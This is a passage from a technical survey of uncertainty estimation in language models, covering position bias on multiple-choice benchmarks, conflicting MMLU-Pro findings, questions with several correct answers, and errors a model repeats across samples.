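| 80% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The calculation assumes that all guesses get the same score, though scores that vary at random among the guesses would give the same result on average. But a model can often rule out some options. A guess between two options is right half the time and has a letter entropy of 0.69, against 1.39 for a guess among four. A score that ranks the narrower guess as safer can therefore have an AUROC above the ceiling. The options can reveal a lot about the answer. When Grace and Wang removed the question but kept the recording and the options, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 54.2%. However, a model that has learned a misconception chooses a wrong letter confidently, which brings the AUROC below the ceiling.

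Lucky guesses are rare on TriviaQA and GSM8K, so results on MMLU are harder to compare with results on those datasets. Lucky guesses may also contribute to the weak results on yes/no questions. In Grace and Wang's experiment, removing the options should have raised the AUROC by preventing most lucky guesses, but the AUROC fell. Other changes, such as the less reliable grading of free answers, must have outweighed the benefit.

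Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh provide a rough check on the size of the effect in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024). They told 14 chat models to reply with only a letter and used the probability of that letter as the confidence. Across five sets of questions, including MMLU, more accurate models had higher average AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83). The ceilings below are calculated as if every question had four options, although one of the five sets has two.

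| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.59 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 0.97 |

Guessing could explain most of Falcon's poor result, but not the difference of 0.158 between SOLAR and GPT-3.5, which have almost the same accuracy. The letter probabilities of some models must therefore be much more informative than those of others. Nearly all the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated.

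### Preferences for a letter or a position

The probability a model gives to an answer letter depends partly on the letter itself. Suppose that, based on content alone, a model would give 0.4 to the right option, 0.3 to one wrong option and 0.15 to each of the other two, but that it doubles the weight of the option at A. If the right option is at A, the model chooses it with a probability of 0.57. If the first wrong option is at A, the model chooses that one instead, with a probability of 0.46. Changing the order changes both the answer and the confidence, even though the probabilities based on content stay the same.

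Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured how the letter of the right answer affects accuracy in 41 models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at every letter. On questions with at least three options, a model's accuracy was on average 16.7 percentage points higher when the right answer was at its best letter than when it was at its worst. Grace and Wang found a larger gap in one audio model, which averaged 54.5% accuracy when the right answer was at A to D and 19.7% when it was at E.

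Two faults can produce these gaps. A model may change its choice when the options are reordered, and the changed choices may favour particular letters. Ok and colleagues call the share of questions with a changed choice the flip rate. Flips were most common where the two leading options had nearly equal probabilities, and the difference between those probabilities distinguished questions that flipped from those that didn't with a median area under the curve of 0.85. Letter probabilities from a single order therefore contain much of the information about which answers would change.

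A method called PriDe estimates a model's preference for each option letter from a small set of questions with reordered options, then divides that preference out of the probabilities. In the same experiment, PriDe cut the average accuracy gap from 16.7 to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Another method asks each question twice, with the options in a given order and in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This cut the gap to 8.2 points and lowered the flip rate.

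The second method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong choice in every order by 6.2 points. An experimenter who takes stability across orders as a sign of confidence would therefore trust more wrong answers. Without such averaging, reordering the options between samples is still better than sampling in a fixed order in one respect, because it exposes a model that chooses A regardless of which answer is listed there. Ok and colleagues didn't test how well flips predict errors on individual questions.

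More accurate models can change their choice on fewer questions when the options are reordered, because at least one of the differing choices must be wrong. A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can change its choice on at most 20% of them. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes tests by Tamba on four commercial models. Consistent with this limit, position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

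The same paper cites evidence that the letter with the highest first-token probability can differ from the one in the written answer. When they differ, the written answer changes less when the options are reordered. An experimenter who takes confidence from the first-token probability but grades the written answer may therefore be matching the confidence for one option with the grade for another.

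### A small-model study with an unexplained result

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) compares token entropy with the entropy of five sampled answers in models with at most 1 billion parameters. The average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, and it was near zero for both right and wrong answers. In one example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered D with an entropy of 0.000 bits, although the right answer was B. Five samples for the same question gave D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.92 bits, the highest possible for five samples with four options.

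Mudgal used the entropy of the samples to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the fallback, accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, rose from 24% to 62%, compared with 28% with token entropy. The approach failed with Gemma3 1B because it gave the same wrong answers every time, so the entropy of its samples stayed low.

The two scores are hard to reconcile. Mudgal attributes the near-zero entropy to letters with probabilities above 0.999. But the sampling settings kept only the most likely tokens needed to reach 95% of the total probability, so a letter that probable would have been the only one left to draw. Five samples could therefore contain four different letters only if the sampled answers differed from the scored one in prompt, wording or some other way.

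Some of the accuracies also suggest that answers were read incorrectly from the responses. On WinoGrande, where guessing between two options gives 50%, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0% and the small Qwen model between 5% and 8%. Responses in the wrong format could cause this, and could also make samples look more varied than they were. The study shows that sampling can reveal uncertainty that a token score misses, but with only 20 to 50 questions per combination and no AUROC, it does not show how often this happens.

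Token entropy can be useful even in a small model. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) found that the entropy of the answer token had an AUROC of 0.70 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU-Pro. This harder version of MMLU has about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, in 14 subject categories.

### Conflicting results on MMLU-Pro

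Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors well when a question requires knowledge and poorly when it requires reasoning. Their main example is Microsoft's Phi-4, for which entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in maths. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same benchmark. Across 80 models, it found an average AUROC more than 10% higher on reasoning subjects than on knowledge subjects.

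The experiments differ in almost everything except the questions.

| | Tao and colleagues | Sychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 80 | 4 |
| Requested output | Short explanation, letter, confidence from 0 to 100 | Number of the chosen option |
| Written reasoning | Yes, brief | Apparently none |
| Score in the main subject comparison | Another model's rating of hedging words such as "probably" | Entropy of the one or two answer tokens |
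| Responses left out | 17% on average | Under 5% |

Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for two other scores, stated confidence and average token probability. They average the token probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation, so the answer letter contributes very little to the score.

Much of the conflict comes from how the word "reasoning" is used. Tao and colleagues count biology as a reasoning subject, together with maths, health and physics. Their knowledge subjects are law, philosophy, history and psychology. The table below sorts the results of Sychev and colleagues into these two groups.

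| Subject | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Health | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Maths | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| **Average, "reasoning"** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Psychology | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Philosophy | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
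| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| **Average, "knowledge"** | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

With this grouping, entropy predicts errors better on average in the reasoning subjects for three of the four models, as Tao and colleagues found. Much of this difference comes from biology, and without it the reasoning average is clearly higher only for Qwen 72B. Entropy predicts errors less well in maths than in biology with every model, but better in maths than in law with three of the four. The choice of model also matters as much as the subject, since entropy predicts maths errors with Qwen 72B exactly as well as biology errors with Phi-4.

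Some of the conflict remains after the grouping. Sychev and colleagues also had a large Mistral model judge how many reasoning steps each question needs, whatever its subject. For all four models, entropy had a lower AUROC on questions that need many steps than on those that need few. It fell from 0.79 to 0.73 with Qwen 72B and from 0.59 to 0.53 with Phi-4.

The lack of written reasoning is a plausible cause of the poor result in maths. A model that has to answer immediately can't work through a long calculation, so its probabilities may reflect which option looks right rather than how well it can solve the problem. Lucky guesses alone can't explain Phi-4's AUROC of 0.55 in maths. With ten options, they would lower it that far only if the model knew about 1% of the answers. Many wrong answers must therefore have had entropies as low as those of right ones.

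The prompt that Tao and colleagues used lets the model work through the calculation and express doubt when a step goes badly. But asking for an explanation might not have helped the entropy score of Sychev and colleagues, because a model tends to give almost all the probability to one letter after reasoning its way to an answer. The benefit would come from scoring the explanation as well, or from sampling several explanations.

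Tao and colleagues tested sampling with the Qwen3 models, scoring confidence as the share of ten further responses that chose the same letter as the original. With the 32-billion-parameter model, this agreement score had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.705 for hedging, 0.689 for stated confidence and 0.688 for average token probability. With the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, hedging had the highest AUROC, at 0.763, and agreement had 0.628. Tao and colleagues suspect that hedging does well in small models partly because these models often ignore the instructions, and the rating model marks such responses, many of which are wrong, as uncertain.

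The omitted responses could matter too. Tao and colleagues dropped any response from which they couldn't extract both an answer and a confidence, including some in which a reasoning model reached its length limit. If this happened more often on hard maths problems, the remaining maths answers would come disproportionately from easier ones. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving one model the maths and biology questions with each prompt, and scoring both the answer token and the whole response each time.

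## Questions with several correct answers

Nearly all the questions in the experiments so far have one correct answer. "Name a noble gas" has at least six, from helium to radon, so a model that can name them all may give a different one each time. Agreement methods treat this variation as a sign of uncertainty.

It is easy to confuse the number of ways to write one answer, the number of distinct correct answers, and the number of ways to reach one answer.

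| Count | "Name a noble gas" | The problem about Beth's cookies | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to write one answer | "neon", "Ne", "It's neon" | "6", "six", "6 cookies" | Group answers by meaning |
| Distinct correct answers | Helium, neon, argon, krypton, xenon, radon | Only 6 | Nothing, from the answers alone |
| Routes to one answer | Few, since the model mostly recalls a name | Many worked solutions | Compare only the final answers |

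A typical GSM8K problem can be solved in many ways but has one correct answer, so comparing only the final answers removes the variation between solutions. Questions with several distinct correct answers are harder to handle. If helium and neon are both correct, for example, grouping equivalent answers should still keep them separate because they are different elements.

Suppose a model gives helium a probability of 0.4, and neon and argon 0.3 each. The entropy is

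$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

A model might answer "helium" 40% of the time and name two other noble gases 30% of the time each. All three answers are correct if the question is "Name a noble gas", but only helium is correct if the question is "Which noble gas has the lowest boiling point?" The model is therefore never wrong on the first question and wrong 60% of the time on the second. For both questions, the entropy is 1.09 nats and the chance that two samples agree is 34%.

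### What entropy can reveal about model uncertainty

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that entropy is informative when a question has one correct answer and that this guarantee disappears when it may have several. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with a reference distribution, $p^*$, which gives each correct answer the share it ought to have. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

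$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Here, model uncertainty means distance from the reference, not disagreement between versions of a model.

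When a question has only one correct answer $y^*$, the reference gives that answer a probability of 1. The data uncertainty is then zero, and the model uncertainty reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$. For the question about boiling points, the model uncertainty is $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92.

When entropy is high, the model uncertainty must also be high. If three answers are possible and their entropy is 1.09, no answer can have a probability much above 0.4. This includes the correct answer, so the model uncertainty must be at least about 0.92.

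Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose that "low" means an entropy of at most 0.325 nats, which implies that the leading answer has a probability $\gamma$ of at least 0.9. The chance that the model uncertainty is then at most $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.11, is at least

$$1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(\text{low entropy})}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the model uncertainty averaged over all questions. If $\bar{L}$ is 0.3 and 60% of questions have low entropy, the chance is at least 78%. On a harder set of questions, with an average of 1.5, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore explains why low entropy is a good sign in a model that is usually right, but not why it should be one on questions chosen to defeat the model.

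When a question may have several correct answers, the reference distribution could be anything. If it matches the model's own probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the model uncertainty is zero. If argon is the only correct answer, the model uncertainty is $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. Any score calculated only from the model's distribution has the same value in both cases, so it cannot identify the model uncertainty. This applies to semantic entropy, sequence probability and every measure of agreement, however they group the answers.

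Combining several models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three models are each certain of a different noble gas. They disagree as much as possible, and the standard decomposition attributes all of this disagreement to model uncertainty. But if the reference distribution assigns each gas a probability of one third, the average of the three models matches it exactly.

### Reference distributions from Wikipedia

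To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues counted how often English Wikipedia states each correct answer and used the counts to estimate how often that answer should appear. A program searched for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the correct answers, and a language model checked whether each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or shares of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

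They applied this to two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, after rewriting the questions to ask for a single answer. The resulting datasets, MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. The measure of success is concordance, the probability that the question with the higher score in a pair also has the higher model uncertainty. As with the AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The table shows the concordance of semantic entropy, calculated from 30 samples per question.

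| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Uncertainty estimates are better for larger Gemma models on TriviaQA but worse on MAQA∗. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model has often learned none of the correct answers and its guesses vary, so high entropy still indicates missing knowledge. A large model's answers also vary when it has learned several correct ones. Detectors trained on hidden states did little better on MAQA∗, with a concordance of at most 0.65.

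The Wikipedia counts are a reasonable but debatable reference. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and results. But Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model with unlimited training data would reproduce such frequencies. It is also not obvious that a model should reproduce them, since oxygen is just as correct an answer as the others, although it appears in fewer passages.

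Simulation can provide exact reference probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets the rules of small artificial worlds, hides part of the information and calculates the probability of an outcome from the rest. In one example, a description of a fictional company implies a probability of default of exactly 0.123. But each of these tasks has only one true outcome, which the model can't fully predict. When a question has several correct answers, no comparable rule determines how often a model should give a particular one, such as "neon".

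Semantic entropy could also still distinguish right answers from wrong ones despite a concordance of 0.52, because a model can have high uncertainty by this definition and still answer correctly. Suppose the reference gives helium, neon and argon one third each, but the model says "helium" 98% of the time and the other two 1% each. Its KL divergence is about 2 nats, which is high, yet every answer it gives is correct. Tomov and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions often behave this way, with an entropy of zero on most questions. They consider this a fault because the model fails to represent the range of answers, though it wouldn't matter to a user who wants only one noble gas.

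### Asking for the full list

Yang and colleagues graded answers as right or wrong and found a much smaller effect. Their dataset, MAQA, has 2,042 questions that ask for every correct answer. Of these, 642 are factual, 400 are mathematical and 1,000 ask which of several yes/no questions have the answer "yes". In one maths problem, a man starts with 50 trees, and each year he plants 10 and cuts down 2. After $x$ years, 30% of the trees die. The model has to find every $x$ that leaves him with between 80 and 100 trees, and the correct answer is 9, 10 and 11.

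The grade is precision, the share of the listed answers that are correct, so a model is not penalized for leaving out correct answers. The table compares average AUROC on MAQA with average AUROC on similar single-answer questions.

| Method | Factual, one answer | Factual, full list | Maths, one answer | Maths, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 0.749 | 0.682 | 0.631 | 0.613 |
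| Agreement, 5 samples | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| Self-report | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.636 |

Agreement hardly changes. Its small drop on factual questions comes mainly from Qwen1.5 7B, where it fell from 0.816 to 0.621. Its average across the other four models rose from 0.808 to 0.830.

Agreement between samples still works as a measure of confidence when a question requires the full list, because that list is the only correct answer. A model that has learned the fire triangle should give heat, fuel and oxygen every time, so its samples will agree. If the question requires only one component, the same model may answer "heat", then "oxygen", then "fuel", and these answers look like guesses even though it has learned all three. Lists also allow partial agreement, so a model that always includes heat and fuel but varies the third item gets an intermediate score.

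Entropy loses more reliability on factual lists because the model still has to choose which item to write first. Yang and colleagues found that as the number of correct answers grew, the highest probability of a correct answer fell while the combined probability of the top five tokens stayed about the same, because the probability had spread from one good option to several.

Entropy's AUROC fell less on maths, perhaps because numbers have a natural order. A model that has worked out the answers 9, 10 and 11 will probably start with 9. Written reasoning, used only for maths, may also have settled the order before the model answered. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

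### Asking for any one answer

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a dataset of 12,000 questions of the form "Name one ...", each with one, two, four or six correct answers. A sixth of the questions are mathematical and ask for a number of a given type within a range. For example, "Name one prime number between 20 and 30" has two correct answers, 23 and 29.

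Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, but its average confidence based on agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Agreement fell nearly three times as much for this model as for the 8-billion-parameter version, which can probably produce fewer of the correct answers.

This matters most when a system has to handle both single-answer and multiple-answer questions. A right answer to a question with six correct answers may get a lower confidence than a wrong answer to a question with one. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.802 on single-answer questions alone and 0.753 on an equal mixture of all four kinds. The AUROC of average token probability fell further, from 0.809 to 0.738. Stated confidence fell only from 0.584 to 0.558, but its AUROC was already low on single-answer questions.

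Wang and colleagues propose adding up the sequence probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of measuring how much the answers agree. This gave the best AUROC on the full mixture, 0.767, and matched the best methods on single-answer questions. But the limit that Tomov and colleagues proved still applies. In the noble gas example, the sum is 1.0 whether all three answers are correct or only helium is. The sum probably helps because a model that is guessing usually spreads its probability over many answers, so a few samples cover only a small part of it. Dividing each answer's probability by the sum, as semantic entropy does, removes that information. When Wang and colleagues normalized the sum in this way, every question got the same score and the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

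MACE questions that differ in how many answers they have also differ in their year ranges, numbers or places. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) match their questions more closely. They started from factual questions in MAQA and wrote three versions of each, which people then checked. One version adds detail so that only one answer is correct. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any answer on the original list. The third leaves out something essential, so nobody could answer it without asking what it refers to. This produced 539 triplets.

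The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) for the versions with one correct answer and with several. Semantic density is the share of the sampled answers' probability that belongs to answers close in meaning to the one being graded.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, one | Llama 3.1 8B, several | Gemma 3 12B, one | Gemma 3 12B, several | Qwen 2.5 14B, one | Qwen 2.5 14B, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
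| Semantic density | 0.741 | 0.528 | 0.589 | 0.401 | 0.470 | 0.490 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Degree matrix | 0.639 | 0.595 | 0.486 | 0.420 | 0.424 | 0.485 |
| Sequence probability | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.539 | 0.550 |
| Two-step self-report | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.572 | 0.400 |

Goloburda and colleagues give a simple reason to expect a fall. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly between them, each answer has probability $1/N$, whose negative log is $\log N$. A model that can name both factions therefore gets an uncertainty score of 0.69 for naming one, and a model that can name six noble gases gets 1.79, though neither score reflects a lack of knowledge.

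Their results only partly support this argument. All five methods in the table did worse with Gemma, but only the self-report clearly did worse with Qwen. With Llama, the score for semantic density fell steeply while the score for semantic entropy rose slightly. The self-report did worse with all three models, although the argument about divided probability doesn't apply to it. Small differences mean little because each PRR depends on about 125 to 190 wrong answers.

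The effect may be weaker than the theory suggests for two reasons. First, all three models are instruction-following models, which tend to repeat one answer, so their samples may agree even when other answers would also be correct. Second, the score only has to rank questions against others of the same kind. If every question had the same number of correct answers and the model divided its probability evenly among them, $\log N$ would add the same amount to the score of every right answer. The effect should be stronger when $N$ varies widely, as it does in the full mixture in MACE.

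### Ambiguous questions

Some questions have several answers only because they are unclear. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,042 questions from Natural Questions and found that more than half could be read in more than one way. For example, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to an anagram or to dyslexia. A person can resolve this kind of ambiguity by asking what the question means, but a request to name a noble gas would still have several correct answers after any clarification.

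When a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, it behaves much as it would with a clear one. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA and found that agreement had nearly the same AUROC on ambiguous questions (0.825) as on clear ones (0.823). Entropy's AUROC was only 0.02 lower on the ambiguous questions, whereas it was 0.11 lower on MAQA's list questions than on single-answer factual questions.

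A model can still be wrong to settle on one reading of a question. Goloburda and colleagues counted a request for clarification as the correct response to their incomplete questions. The three models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, so nearly all their responses to these questions counted as wrong. When the test mixed incomplete and clear questions, it therefore largely measured whether an uncertainty score was higher for the incomplete ones. The two-step self-report did best at this with Qwen, at 0.556, but poorly with Llama, at 0.372.

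If ambiguity raises uncertainty scores for reasons unrelated to error, a system that detects ambiguity should be able to correct for it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with a small trained model that predicts errors from uncertainty scores. They added a second model that estimates whether the question is ambiguous, and used its estimate to combine two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. For comparison, they used the dataset's ambiguity labels to choose between the two predictors. The PRR with Qwen3 14B was as follows.

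| Dataset | Scores used | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

When semantic entropy was the error predictor's only uncertainty score, adding estimated ambiguity helped more than adding the labels, even though the estimates were often wrong (their AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another likely reason is that the second model's estimate draws on other uncertainty scores, which add information about errors that semantic entropy lacks. This would explain why the gain nearly disappears when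 the error predictor already has all six scores. The remaining gain, between 0.001 and 0.02, is a better guide to the value of knowing that a question is ambiguous.

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that TriviaQA has no data uncertainty. Using labels from a language model, Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous. But the accuracies they report for clear questions, ambiguous questions and the whole set are consistent only if nearly half the questions are ambiguous. With either figure, some of the disagreement between sampled answers on TriviaQA probably comes from ambiguity in the questions.

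Qwen3 14B answered 55% of the clear AmbigQA questions correctly but only 50% of the ambiguous ones, even though the grader accepted an answer to any listed reading. Ambiguity therefore didn't make questions easier, whereas having more correct answers does in MACE. High uncertainty on an ambiguous question can thus be justified because the model may well be wrong.

### Maths problems with several solutions

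A maths problem with one final answer avoids most of these difficulties. At most one number is correct, so samples that give different numbers can't all be right, and the theorem about high entropy applies. Solutions that reach the same number in different ways also provide some check on one another. *Self-consistency*, a common way to improve accuracy, relies on this by sampling several chains of reasoning and choosing the most frequent final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the vote can succeed even if only 30% of the chains are right, provided the wrong ones end in many different numbers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that the vote fails when a wrong answer is the most likely one.

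Many maths problems have more than one correct answer. A problem might ask for a prime in a given range, a counterexample to a claim, or a function whose derivative is $2\sin x\cos x$. Both $\sin^2 x$ and $-\cos^2 x$ are correct answers to the last problem. They differ by 1, so a test for symbolic equivalence correctly classifies them as not equivalent, and an agreement score then counts two correct answers as a disagreement.

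If a question has finitely many solutions, asking for all of them gives it a single correct answer, the complete list, as in MAQA. When asked for a function whose derivative is $\sin 2x$, the model could give the general form, $\sin^2 x + C$, but a program would then have to recognize that $-\cos^2 x + C$ describes the same set of functions. For some problems, a program can check each answer directly, for example by differentiating it, so there is no need to measure agreement between answers.

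Agreement is harder to measure for proofs because they have no short final answer to compare. One student may prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ by induction, and another by arranging dots in a square. Both proofs are valid but share almost no steps. An agreement score based on the text of the proofs would be low for a model that produces both, and could be high for a model that repeats one flawed argument.

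Researchers can instead measure agreement about whether a proof is correct. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a model checks each proof three times for missing cases and invalid steps, giving a verdict of correct or incorrect each time. The experiment records whether the verdicts match. Whether a proof is correct has a single answer, but the score reflects the checker's uncertainty about the proof, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. With only two possible verdicts, some agreement will also occur by chance. Requiring every check to agree reduces this, but the share of proofs with unanimous verdicts fell steadily as the number of checks rose to seven.

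## Errors the model repeats and errors that vary

Agreement and semantic entropy can detect an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. For the problem about Beth's cookies, the entropy of five samples is zero whether they all give 6, which is correct, or all give 1.5, which is wrong. Grouping the answers more accurately doesn't help, because the score depends on how the answers are spread, not on whether they are correct.

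Errors of both kinds occur in both tasks, although factual errors seem to repeat and mathematical errors seem to vary. For example, a model that has learned the misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably repeat it every time, while one that slips when multiplying 4 by 24 may get 92 once and 98 the next time.

| | The wrong answer varies | The wrong answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
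| Factual question | The model never learned a name and guesses a different one each time | The model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia |
| Maths problem | A slip in multiplication leads to 5.75 cookies each, then 6.125 | The model overlooks that Beth bakes four batches and gets 1.5 every time |

Farquhar and colleagues give a medical example of a guessed fact. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D instead. They designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors like this one, and they explicitly exclude misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

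Some errors recur more often than others. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that every sample contains it is 77% for five samples (0.95⁵) and 46% for fifteen. Drawing more samples can therefore reveal disagreement when the first few all gave the same wrong answer, but not when the model makes the error practically every time.

### Unanimous wrong answers to factual questions

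In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers to SciQ and TriviaQA questions by whether the model repeated them. They took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If an entailment model classified all 16 as equivalent, they counted the error as consistent. They then tested each method on two sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, all consistent in one set and all varying in the other. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

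| Method | SciQ, consistent | SciQ, varying | TriviaQA, consistent | TriviaQA, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Hidden-state detector, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Of the methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting varying errors and the worst at detecting consistent ones. The failure follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error. Such an error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, so it can tie with a right answer but never score as more uncertain. If the same samples were used to classify the errors and to compute the entropy, the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.5. It reached 0.54 in one case, so the two calculations must have differed slightly. The other methods' drops on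 consistent errors are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. They suggest that a model's token probabilities and hidden states also look more normal when it repeats an error.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer varying errors than the smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

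Different models often make different consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Checking answers against a second model could therefore catch many of these errors, though this may not hold on other tests. A study of more than 350 models, cited in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found that two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. This figure should be higher than the 9.6% because it counts only cases in which both models err.

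Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in *Semantic Energy* that nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets, but their results support this for only one of four combinations of model and dataset.

| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 44% of unanimous answers wrong | 25% |
| ERNIE 21B | 23% | 14% |

Chinese SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, agreement among the model's answers failed as a measure of uncertainty on the English SimpleQA for the opposite reason, apparently because the model's guesses varied on nearly every question.

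To rank unanimous answers, Ma and colleagues use logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Two tokens with logits of 20 and 10 get the same probabilities as two tokens with logits of 12 and 2, but Ma and colleagues argue that the larger values indicate that the model has seen more relevant training data. For a group $\mathbb{C}$ of answers with the same meaning, their score is

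$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \mathbb{C}} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_{i,t}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. On unanimous answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. The improvement is real but modest, and its theoretical basis is uncertain. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary training doesn't fix the overall size of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the loss unchanged.

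### Repeated wrong answers in maths

Voting works well on maths problems when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that taking the most common of 40 answers raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM 540B, an early large model from Google, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

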